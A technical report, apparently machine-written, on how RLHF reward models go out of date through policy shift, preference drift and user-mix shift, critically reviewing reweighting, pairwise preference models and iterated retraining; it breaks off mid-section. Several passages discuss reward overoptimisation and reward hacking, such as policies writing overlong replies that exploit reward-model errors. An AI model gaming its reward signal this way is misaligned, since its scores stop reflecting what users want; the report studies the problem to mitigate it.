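# Keeping reward models accurate as policies and user preferences change in dialogue training

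## How reward models are used in dialogue training and three ways they go out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone, tact or the right amount of detail. People compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will choose. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over replies, given a conversation.

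The reward model replaces human judges in the last stage of training because that stage needs far more judgements than people could supply. This works only while its predictions match the choices people would make. The predictions can stop matching because the policy starts producing replies unlike the ones people compared, because people change their minds, or because different people start using the product.

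RLHF once dominated post-training, which turns a model trained on web text into an assistant, but it is now only one part of that process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. Reward models are still used for questions no program can check, such as whether a reply should run to 80 words or 300. For example, DeepSeek's training of its R1 reasoning model ends with a stage that combines checkable problems with preference reward models.

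### From comparisons to a score

Developers first train the pretrained model on example conversations with good replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then sample two replies from the SFT model to the same conversation and ask a person which is better. The conversation, the two replies and the judgement make one comparison. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

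A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of reply $y$ to conversation $x$. The Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices by assuming that the chance of preferring one reply to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

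A difference of 0 gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all comparisons, the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the reply the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 when it trails by 1.

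The formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a conversation changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and scores from different conversations are not on a common scale. The difference also doesn't distinguish weak agreement from strong disagreement. If 73% of labels favour one reply, the best-fitting difference is 1, whether everyone mildly prefers that reply or 73% of people are certain it is better and the rest are certain it is worse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual formalism assumes a single human whose desires fit some reward function, which is unrealistic in several ways.

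### From a score to an update

The last stage trains the policy $\pi$, starting from the SFT model, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's replies, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the policy produces a reply 20 times as often as the reference model did, the log ratio for that reply is $\log 20$, or about 3 nats, and its penalty is about $3\beta$. The penalty keeps the policy's replies similar to those for which the reward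 model has data.

The size of $\beta$ also determines how much damage a wrong score can do. The ideal solution of this objective multiplies each reply's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) derives from this that an error of $\Delta r$ in the difference between two replies' scores multiplies their relative odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, an error of 1 makes the odds of the wrongly favoured reply over the other 7.4 times what they should be. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, so the actual distortion also depends on the optimiser and the model's capacity.

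The algorithms for this stage share one step. The policy generates a reply, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm computes the reply's advantage, which is its score minus the expected score for that conversation. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. The algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score.

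Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the early systems, trains another large network to predict the expected score at each token. It also stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the desired direction since the batch was sampled. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drop the extra network and instead sample several replies to the same conversation. Suppose four replies score 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the best reply, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores, 2, to get an advantage of 4. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four, 3, and divides by their standard deviation, 1.87, to get 1.6. Both methods cancel the arbitrary constant in the scores, so the policy learns from how the reward model ranks and spaces replies to one conversation. In the standard set-up, an episode is a single reply, so the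 score does not cover what the user writes next.

Data are on-policy when the current version of the policy wrote the replies, and off-policy when an earlier version or another model did. Training is online when new replies, with new scores or labels, are added as it runs, and offline when it uses a fixed dataset. In the standard pipeline, the policy trains online on its own replies, which are on-policy or nearly so, since most implementations take a few steps per batch. The reward model that scores those replies was trained offline, on comparisons between replies from the SFT model.

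Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It inverts the ideal solution above to write a reply's reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every reply to the conversation. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss can train the policy directly on comparisons. By default, this training is offline and off-policy.

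### Three kinds of change

A comparison has a probability that splits into factors. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as the probability of the prompt, times the probability of each of the two replies under the policy, times the probability of the label. Adding the user $u$ who does the judging gives

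$$P(u,x)\;\times\;\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)\;\times\;P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,u)$$

Each kind of change alters one factor and leaves the others alone:

- Policy shift is a change in $\pi$, the distribution of replies, which training the policy brings about.
- Preference drift is a change over time in $P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,u)$, the probability that the same user, shown the same two replies, picks the first.
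- User-mix shift is a change in $P(u,x)$, the distribution of users and of what they ask.

Published work draws similar distinctions but uses conflicting names for them. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) use "reward shift" for the mismatch between the replies a reward model was trained on and the replies it now scores, which this report calls policy shift. They split that mismatch into a part due to prompts and a part due to the policy, and they hold the target reward fixed, so preference drift cannot occur in their theory. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sorts shifts by the component that changes, but covers reinforcement learning in general. Its "initial-state" shift corresponds roughly to new prompts and its "reward mechanism" shift to preference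 drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labels that change over time separately from unusual outputs caused by the policy. It proposes calibration tasks and periodic audits for the labels, and further rounds of data collection for the outputs.

The reward model for a chatbot whose replies vary in length can go out of date in all three ways. Suppose the SFT model writes replies of 50 to 200 words. A typical pair has one reply of 80 words and one of 160, and 70% of labels favour the longer one because it leaves less out. The reward model learns to score the longer reply 0.85 higher and, more generally, to favour length.

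**Training produces replies longer than any that people compared.** Longer replies score higher, so the policy drifts to 600 words, where the reward model's score is an extrapolation from shorter replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length as an example of a feature that tracks quality inside the training data but not outside it, and reports that optimised policies had written very long answers where a short one would have been preferred. Reply lengths and KL divergence give an early warning of policy shift without new labels, but checking whether the reward model is now wrong requires new comparisons between 600-word replies and shorter ones.

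The old labels are all still correct, since anyone who judged the 80-word and 160-word replies again would make the same choices, but they cover replies the policy no longer writes. Some repair methods depend on the labels still being correct. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons by an importance weight, the ratio of a data point's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. The label probability is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving a ratio of reply probabilities that the developer can compute from the two models.

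**The same users come to prefer short replies**, perhaps because the novelty has worn off and they now skim. On the same pair, the share preferring the longer reply falls from 70% to 35%, and the correct reward difference moves from +0.85 to −0.62. The policy need not have changed, so tracking reply lengths and KL divergence does not detect this preference drift. Asking the same people about the same pairs again does. A hundred repeated labels are enough to show a 35-point drop clearly, but a drop from 70% to 65% would take about 700 labels at each date to distinguish from chance, even if the labels were independent.

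In this case the old labels no longer describe what users prefer, and collecting more of them or reweighting them by reply probabilities only makes the reward model estimate the outdated preference more precisely. Mixing old and new labels does not help much either. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each predicts a 52.5% preference for the longer reply, a reward difference of +0.10, which matches neither period. The developer has to discard old labels, give them less weight, or let the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time.

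**Voice users arrive.** They hear replies read aloud, and only 20% of them prefer the longer one. Text users still prefer it 70% of the time. No individual's preferences have changed, but the majority preference flips from long to short once voice users exceed 40% of the total. At an even split, the average preference for the longer reply is 45%, which corresponds to a reward difference of −0.20. A reward model that isn't given the user type learns this one difference for everybody, although the right difference is +0.85 for text users and −1.39 for voice users. Voice users probably also ask different things, so the prompts change too.

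A developer can see a user-mix shift directly in usage logs if the product records the channel. Comparisons broken down by group confirm the shift if preferences on the same pairs hold steady within each group while the overall average changes. The old labels still describe the people who gave them, but they no longer represent each group in the right proportion. The developer can give voice users' labels more weight, but only if the old data include some. It helps more to give the reward model the channel as an input, because one network can then learn both groups' preferences, and later changes in the proportions won't make its scores wrong.

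These changes are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Suppose the developer has only pooled labels, with no record of who gave them, and sees the preference for longer replies fall from 70% to 45%. This could happen because text users changed their minds or because voice users arrived, and the developer would need to treat the old data differently in each case.

The annotators are often not the users, either. About half of OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34, according to figures that Casper and colleagues collected. Labels from a stable panel of hired annotators would not reflect the arrival of voice users or a change in text users' preferences. The panel's labels can also change when users' preferences have not, because judgements vary with fatigue, instructions and interface design, as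 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces how a systematic shift in labels affects the fitted reward differences and, through them, the policy. Having annotators relabel old pairs can show that the labels have changed, but finding out whose preferences changed requires a second panel or evidence from users.

### Simulating people with a gold reward model

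Measuring any of this with human labels is expensive, because estimating a preference probability accurately takes many labels per pair. Most controlled experiments therefore replace human judgement with a gold reward model, which is larger than the reward models being studied. Gao and colleagues, who introduced this design, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised against the proxies. At every stage they could check the replies' gold scores, which the simulation defines as true quality.

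The design lets developers measure overoptimisation, the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reserves the word for an actual fall in true reward, whereas Ackermann and colleagues include stagnation, as this definition does. A developer who relies on human judges sees only the reward model's score for most of a run, but a gold model lets the developer track true quality as well. The gold model's score typically rises before it flattens or falls.

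Later studies use the same design at different scales. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They score more than a million replies to 128 test prompts, too many for a human panel. In one variant they draw labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the better reply, which reverses 33.6% of the labels. They pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 sampled replies, or reweight the samples as an ideally trained policy would, and leave human preferences and policy training to future work. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) trains policies over four rounds of fresh comparisons, but at a much smaller scale, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy of 410 million.

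The argument for the simulation is that a small network imitating a large one resembles a large network imitating people, who are more complicated still. This is plausible for policy shift, which concerns how a proxy behaves outside its training data. Even there, Gao and colleagues warn that the result might not transfer, since reward models may resemble one another more than any of them resembles a person. Their gold model and proxies share the GPT-3 architecture, so a proxy could make the same errors as the gold model, which would make the measured gap between the two too small. They say the main limitation of their work is that the simulation leaves out the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

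The standard design provides no evidence about preference drift or changes in the mix of users. A gold model is a fixed function of the conversation and the reply, so its scores for the 80-word and 160-word replies never change during the experiment, and preferences cannot drift. It is also a single judge, so there is no mix of users to shift. Random labels only add noise around these constant preferences. Good results in these simulations therefore show only that a method copes with a changing policy when preferences are constant. Testing more than that would require replacing the gold model partway through, or using several that disagree and varying their proportions, and none of these studies does either.

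## Why a changing policy makes a fixed reward model inaccurate, and reweighting old comparisons

Policy shift leaves every old label correct, so one might expect a large enough set of old comparisons to keep a reward model accurate whatever the policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even an unlimited set may not be enough. Their argument has three premises:

- Given unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's replies, training finds the reward model that best predicts judgements of those replies, out of all the reward models the network can represent.
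- None of the reward models the network can represent matches human judgement exactly.
- Training moves the policy, so the replies that need scoring are no longer the SFT model's.

The second premise means that even the best-fitting reward model makes errors. These errors can be large on replies that were rare in the old data, because such replies have little effect on the fit. The policy may then start producing those replies. Different parameters for the same network would predict judgements of the current replies better, and would generally give a different policy gradient. Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift under misspecification, meaning that the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same, and the model cannot represent that relation exactly.

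Suppose the true reward for the previous section's chatbot rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, following $r = 1.77L - 0.295L^2$, where $L$ is the length in hundreds of words. This gives the 160-word reply its lead of 0.85 over the 80-word one. Suppose also that the reward model is linear in length. Fitted to replies of 50 to 200 words, it has a slope of about 1 per hundred words. It therefore predicts that 73% of people prefer a 600-word reply to a 500-word one, but only 19% do. More comparisons of replies in the 50-to-200-word range would not correct this error.

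### Testing the premises

The first premise is the least controversial. It describes a limit that real training only approaches, and a finite dataset adds further error.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the reward model in the example could draw a parabola, comparisons of short replies would determine both coefficients, and therefore the score of a 600-word reply. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. When the model class contains the truth, unweighted fitting on old data reaches the right answer on the new distribution, under some regularity conditions. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ data points, times a factor that grows when the new inputs vary in ways the old ones barely did. No other method that uses only the old labels does better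 by more than a constant factor, and reweighting needs more data to do as well. So if the model class contains the truth, policy shift would make the reward model slower to learn but wouldn't cause a lasting error. If new comparisons are too expensive, the developer should then collect more of the old kind and leave them unweighted.

Ge and colleagues think that large modern models come close to this case because they are so expressive. The class almost certainly does not contain the exact truth for human preferences, since a single Bradley-Terry reward function cannot in general reproduce the pooled choices of people who disagree. But the argument applies to any mismatch, however small, so it does not show that the resulting error is large. The experiments don't settle this either. Ackermann and colleagues always mark the reply with the higher gold score as preferred, whereas a Bradley-Terry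 model with finite scores always gives the other reply some chance of being preferred. This alone creates a mismatch in their simulation, even if a small network can rank the replies correctly.

A fixed reward model does not always become less accurate as the policy changes. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the Bradley-Terry loss of a fixed reward model on the current policy's replies, using a gold model for the labels. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the loss fell in the later part of each training stage, after the reward had levelled off. They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a strong penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward. In that run the loss dropped below its starting value, so the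 reward model predicted the gold model's judgements better on the new replies than it had on the SFT model's replies. The distance the policy has moved is evidently a poor guide by itself to how much accuracy the reward model has lost, because the kind of reply the policy has moved towards also matters.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because Ackermann and colleagues show only that the old fit can do no better on current replies than the best fit for those replies. The two could be equally good. They also bound how much worse unweighted fitting can be than their own method, and point out that this bound does not vanish with unlimited data. Since it is an upper bound, a lasting gap is possible but not proven. The best fit in their comparison is also only the best the network can do, which may still differ from what people want.

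### The importance weight

The direct remedy is to have people judge pairs of the current policy's replies, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead use the importance weight described earlier. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the SFT model, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the current policy and $\ell$ for the loss on one comparison. The average loss under the new distribution equals an average over the old data in which each comparison has a weight $w$:

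$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w\,\ell]$$

Split into factors, the weight is

$$w=\frac{P(x)\;\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)\;P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)}{P(x)\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)\;P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

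If the current policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write one reply and half as likely to write the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5.

The label probability cancels only if preferences have not changed. Under preference drift, the weight would need an extra factor, the new probability of the label divided by the old one. In the earlier example, the share preferring the longer reply falls from 70% to 35%, so labels that favour that reply would need a factor of 0.35/0.70, or 0.5, and labels that favour the shorter one would need a factor of 0.65/0.30, or about 2.2. The method cannot correct preference drift because computing these factors requires the new share of 35%, which is what the developer is trying to learn. For a user-mix shift, usage logs can supply the missing ratio. If voice users grow from 10% to 50% of the total, for example, their labels need a factor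 of 5.

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), multiplies the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities but doesn't divide by the SFT model's. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this correction is right only if the SFT model was equally likely to write every possible reply.

The weight that Ackermann and colleagues use is always defined, because a language model gives every possible reply a probability above zero. But a finite dataset may contain none of the replies that the new policy typically writes. Replies that the new policy is at least $e^{20}$ times as likely to write as the SFT model have a total probability of at most 1 under the new policy, so their total probability under the SFT model is at most $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion. Ackermann and colleagues use 278,496 comparisons, which contain 556,992 replies, so the chance that even one such reply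 appears among them is at most about one in a thousand. Yet their policies moved tens of nats from the SFT model, so such replies are typical of what the policies ended up writing. Reweighting can give more influence to old replies that resemble the new ones, but it can't add replies that the SFT model almost never wrote.

The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove for the weighted fit reflects this difficulty. With high probability, the fit's loss on current replies exceeds the best the network could achieve by at most the sum of two terms. One depends on how flexible the reward model is, and the other on the largest possible loss on a single comparison. Both shrink to zero as comparisons accumulate, and both are proportional to the largest weight, $W$. With 278,496 comparisons, a maximum loss of 5 and 95% confidence, the second term alone is $0.026W$. It exceeds 0.69, the loss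 of a model that guesses at random, once $W$ passes about 27, which corresponds to a log ratio of 3.3 nats.

### Retraining in stages

In theory the developer should refit the reward model after every policy update, since each update changes the weights. That would cost far too much, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They call the method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. Each stage has three steps:

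1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage the current policy is the SFT model and every weight is 1.
2. Train the policy with PPO on 100,000 sampled replies. The KL penalty now measures divergence from the policy as it stood at the start of the stage, because the new reward model should be most accurate near that policy.
3. Reset PPO's value network, which predicts the expected score, and the optimiser's running averages. Both were tuned to the reward model that the next stage replaces.

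Three stages took 653 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO. Generating replies takes most of the time in both.

In the experiments, stages of 100,000 replies reached a higher gold score than stages of 50,000 or 25,000 at the same KL divergence, although the theory suggests that shorter stages should work better because the reward model spends less time out of date. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is the value network, which makes poor predictions just after a reset. But the value network can't be the whole explanation, because longer stages between changes of the KL reference still helped in their 2026 follow-up, which used a variant of GRPO that has no value network.

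### What the experiments found

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy task. The "reply" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that square, and the first policy samples points from a broad bell curve around the centre. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, too few to represent the surface. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell, while the reward model quickly became less accurate at ranking pairs of the policy's own points. When they refitted the reward model with the raw weights after every 200,000 samples, it ranked points near the current policy more accurately, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages.

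This confirms that the mechanism can work when the setup is designed to satisfy its assumptions. It is also an easy case for importance weights, because two broad distributions over a square overlap far more than two language models' distributions over texts of 50 or 100 tokens.

The language-model experiments used the gold-model design, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork in place of people. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests from AlpacaFarm, a dataset that was limited to replies of at most 106 tokens. The policies came from two openly available model families, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. The table gives the percentage of replies that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference reply.

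| Task and policy | DPO | PPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO instead of PPO) | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

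The improvement in summarisation is large. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three stages, so a gain of 10.7 points is unlikely to be noise. Every other row comes from a single run. WPO reached 47.0% on the first row's task. Reward Learning on Policy, which retrains the reward model on the new policy's replies with machine-made labels, reached 57.1%, less than plain PPO. In a separate single run, five stages reached 74.9%, barely more than the 74.4% reached by four.

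The evidence is weaker on chat, which matters most for dialogue training. On Qwen, three stages beat PPO by 3.4 points and DPO by 1.9, but on Pythia the third stage did slightly worse than the second. Differences of this size in single runs could easily come from the random seed.

Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the summarisation experiment using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to both label the training pairs and judge the results. PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 57.0% of comparisons, compared with 62.9% for two stages and 70.4% for three. The gain therefore does not depend on one particular gold model. But because the same model provided the labels and the judgements, this version is no closer to a test against human preferences.

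The paper's explanation is that reweighting makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's replies, but it reports that accuracy only for the toy task. The evidence that this happens in language models is indirect, because the main results and appendices give win rates, gold scores, KL divergences and running times, but not how well each retrained reward model ranks the replies it has to score.

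### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

The full method differs from PPO in several ways, and an ablation on one Pythia 1B summarisation run separates the effects of some of these differences. PPO alone reached 59.6%. Resetting the value network and optimiser brought it to 60.0%. Keeping the original reward model but moving the KL reference brought it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three.

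The moving reference alone thus accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the three-stage version and 7.9 of the 9.0 gained by the two-stage version. Reweighting accounts for at most the remaining 4.2 points in the three-stage version. Those points also include the effects of combining the moving reference with the resets and of training a new reward model at each stage. The ablation has no run that retrains the reward model with every weight set to 1.

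Retraining could help even if the weights did nothing. With a moving reference, the ideal policy at the end of each stage is the previous policy multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. After three stages with reward models $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{old}}\;e^{(r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{old}}\;e^{\bar r/(\beta/3)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the three. The policy ends up optimising an average of three reward models under a penalty a third as strong. If the three networks differ at all, for instance because of random initialisation or the order of the data, averaging cancels some of their separate errors. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, so this is only a plausible rival explanation for the last few points.

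The weights give another reason for doubt. Raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons would dominate the fit, so in the language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues flatten each weight by raising it to a small power, 0.001 in their main setting. If a comparison's two replies are together $e^{50}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the SFT model, its raw weight is about $5\times10^{21}$, which should outweigh all the other comparisons combined. Its flattened weight is $e^{50\times0.001}=e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, which gives it only 5% more influence than a weight of 1.

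Even that overstates the effect, because the old data almost never contain such a pair. More commonly, the current policy has become much less likely to write the pair. If the pair's log probability has fallen by 50 nats, its flattened weight is 0.95. The main experiments also compare the new distribution with a mixture of 90% old and 10% new, which caps the raw weight at 10 and the flattened weight at $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002. Most comparisons must therefore have had nearly equal weights. The appendix likens the exponent of 0.001 to a geometric mean of the probability ratios over all tokens. For two replies of 106 tokens each, the exponent for that mean would be 1/212, almost five times as large.

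If reweighting caused the improvement, stronger weights should change the result systematically. Ackermann and colleagues tried four exponents with two stages, without the mixture. The third column of the table shows how each exponent affects a comparison at minus 50 nats.

| Exponent | Win rate (%) | Weight at −50 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.003 | 70.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 74.3 | 0.61 |
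| 0.03 | 72.2 | 0.22 |

PPO reached a 64.4% win rate in the same experiment. All four exponents had higher win rates, but the win rate shows no trend as the weights grow stronger. The experiment did not include an exponent of zero, which would switch reweighting off and leave everything else in place. I think most of the gain has other causes, and reweighting could contribute anywhere from nothing to a few points.

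In the 2026 follow-up, Ackermann and colleagues dropped reweighting. They kept one reward model throughout, trained the policy with GRPO and moved the KL reference every 200 steps. On summarisation, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 0.5B, but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for Qwen 1.5B. The Pythia 1B result is higher than the 73.6% of the full reweighting method, though the algorithm and tuning differ too much for a fair comparison. On AlpacaFarm chat, the moving reference showed no consistent benefit over a fixed one, with 17.4% against 16.9%, 27.1% against 27.6% and 49.2% against 52.8% for three sizes of Qwen.

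It is not settled why a moving reference helps. In the follow-up's experiments, it worked better than any of the weaker fixed penalties tried, and better than a penalty that weakened on the same schedule. This is surprising because, with a single reward model, the ideal policy after $k$ stages is the same as the one a fixed reference would give with a penalty of $\beta/k$. Ackermann and colleagues propose that long stages let the policy settle where small changes to its parameters barely alter the score, and that reward models tend to be more accurate there. The falling loss they measured late in each stage fits this account, but their proof assumes policies that choose points in a continuous space, not text.

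Earlier work gives another reason to expect little from importance weighting in large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers and fine-tuned the language model BERT with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the networks' decisions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. Weights matter when a model has to accept errors on some examples to reduce errors on others, which a network that fits every training example does not have to do. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of the effect, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset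 Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

This problem may affect reward models less because developers often train them for a single pass over the data, as in the 2026 follow-up, and weights still have an effect at that point. Penalising large parameters also restored some of the effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. But the largest weight ratio they tested, 256 to 1, is a log ratio of only 5.5 nats, a small fraction of the log ratios that arise between language models.

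### Comparing pairs instead of scoring replies

Another response to the second premise is to use a model that can represent more kinds of preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes the conversation and both replies together as input and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The paper then looks for a policy that no other policy beats under this model, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

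They claim that a pairwise model depends much less than a reward model on the policy that wrote the training replies. A reward model must compress all of a reply's comparisons into one score, and the best score depends on which replies it was compared with. In their example, three equal groups of people judge replies A, B and C, and each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. B beats A two times in three, A beats C two times in three, and C beats B two times in three. If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives every reply the same score. If the policy wrote only A and B, the best fit puts B 0.69 above A, even though people's preferences are the same. A pairwise model can store all three probabilities, so its ideal fit is the same for either dataset, except on pairs missing from the data.

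Pairwise models lose this advantage when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, because a reward model with enough capacity then also has a single best fit, up to a constant, whichever policy generated the replies. Pairwise models thus remove the misspecification caused by the Bradley-Terry assumption, but not the misspecification caused by a network too small to represent people's judgements. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with approximate models or finite data, the learned preferences may still depend on which replies the data cover. For example, a pairwise model trained only on replies of 50 to 200 words still has to extrapolate to compare replies of 600 words.

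The pairwise form does not help with preference drift either, because it learns the preference probabilities that held when people gave their labels. The Nash objective does handle small changes in the user mix better than maximising a reward. If one of the three groups becomes slightly smaller or larger than the others, a policy that maximises the reward without a KL penalty switches from writing only A to writing only B, while the equilibrium policy keeps writing each of the three replies about a third of the time. The developer still needs up-to-date preferences to find the new equilibrium.

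Munos and colleagues tested their algorithms on summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as judge. The judge preferred one version's summaries to those of an ordinary RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. They say the comparison isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, since the two rely on different learned models of unknown relative quality. The experiment also doesn't vary the policy that generated the training data, so the claim that pairwise models are less sensitive to that policy rests on the theoretical argument.

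## Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons

Importance weights and pairwise models both rely on comparisons the developer already has. Iterated RLHF adds new ones, made on replies that the latest policy writes. Each round has four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two replies to each of a set of prompts, and people choose between them.
2. The developer adds the new comparisons to the old ones, or replaces the old ones with them.
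3. The developer trains a new reward model on the result.
4. The developer trains a policy against the new reward model, and this policy writes the replies for the next round.

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier examples has drifted to replies of 500 to 600 words, and the developer collects comparisons of these replies. People usually prefer the shorter of the two, so even the linear reward model, once retrained, lowers its score by about 1.5 for each additional hundred words. The next policy therefore writes shorter replies.

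However, the linear model is accurate only near the replies it was fitted to. A long training run would shorten replies well below the 300-word optimum, and the next round would have to lengthen them again. Keeping the old comparisons does not help this model. When fitted to equal numbers of old and new pairs, it has a slope of −0.38 and predicts that 42% of people prefer the 160-word reply to the 80-word one, but 70% actually do. A reward model this simple does best when fitted only to recent comparisons, while one that can represent the whole curve can learn from all of them. Experiments are needed to determine which case real reward models resemble.

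### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the practice of retraining reward models on fresh comparisons to OpenAI's work on summarisation in 2020. Bai, Jones and colleagues used it at the AI company Anthropic, updating the reward models and policies of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant roughly every week, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

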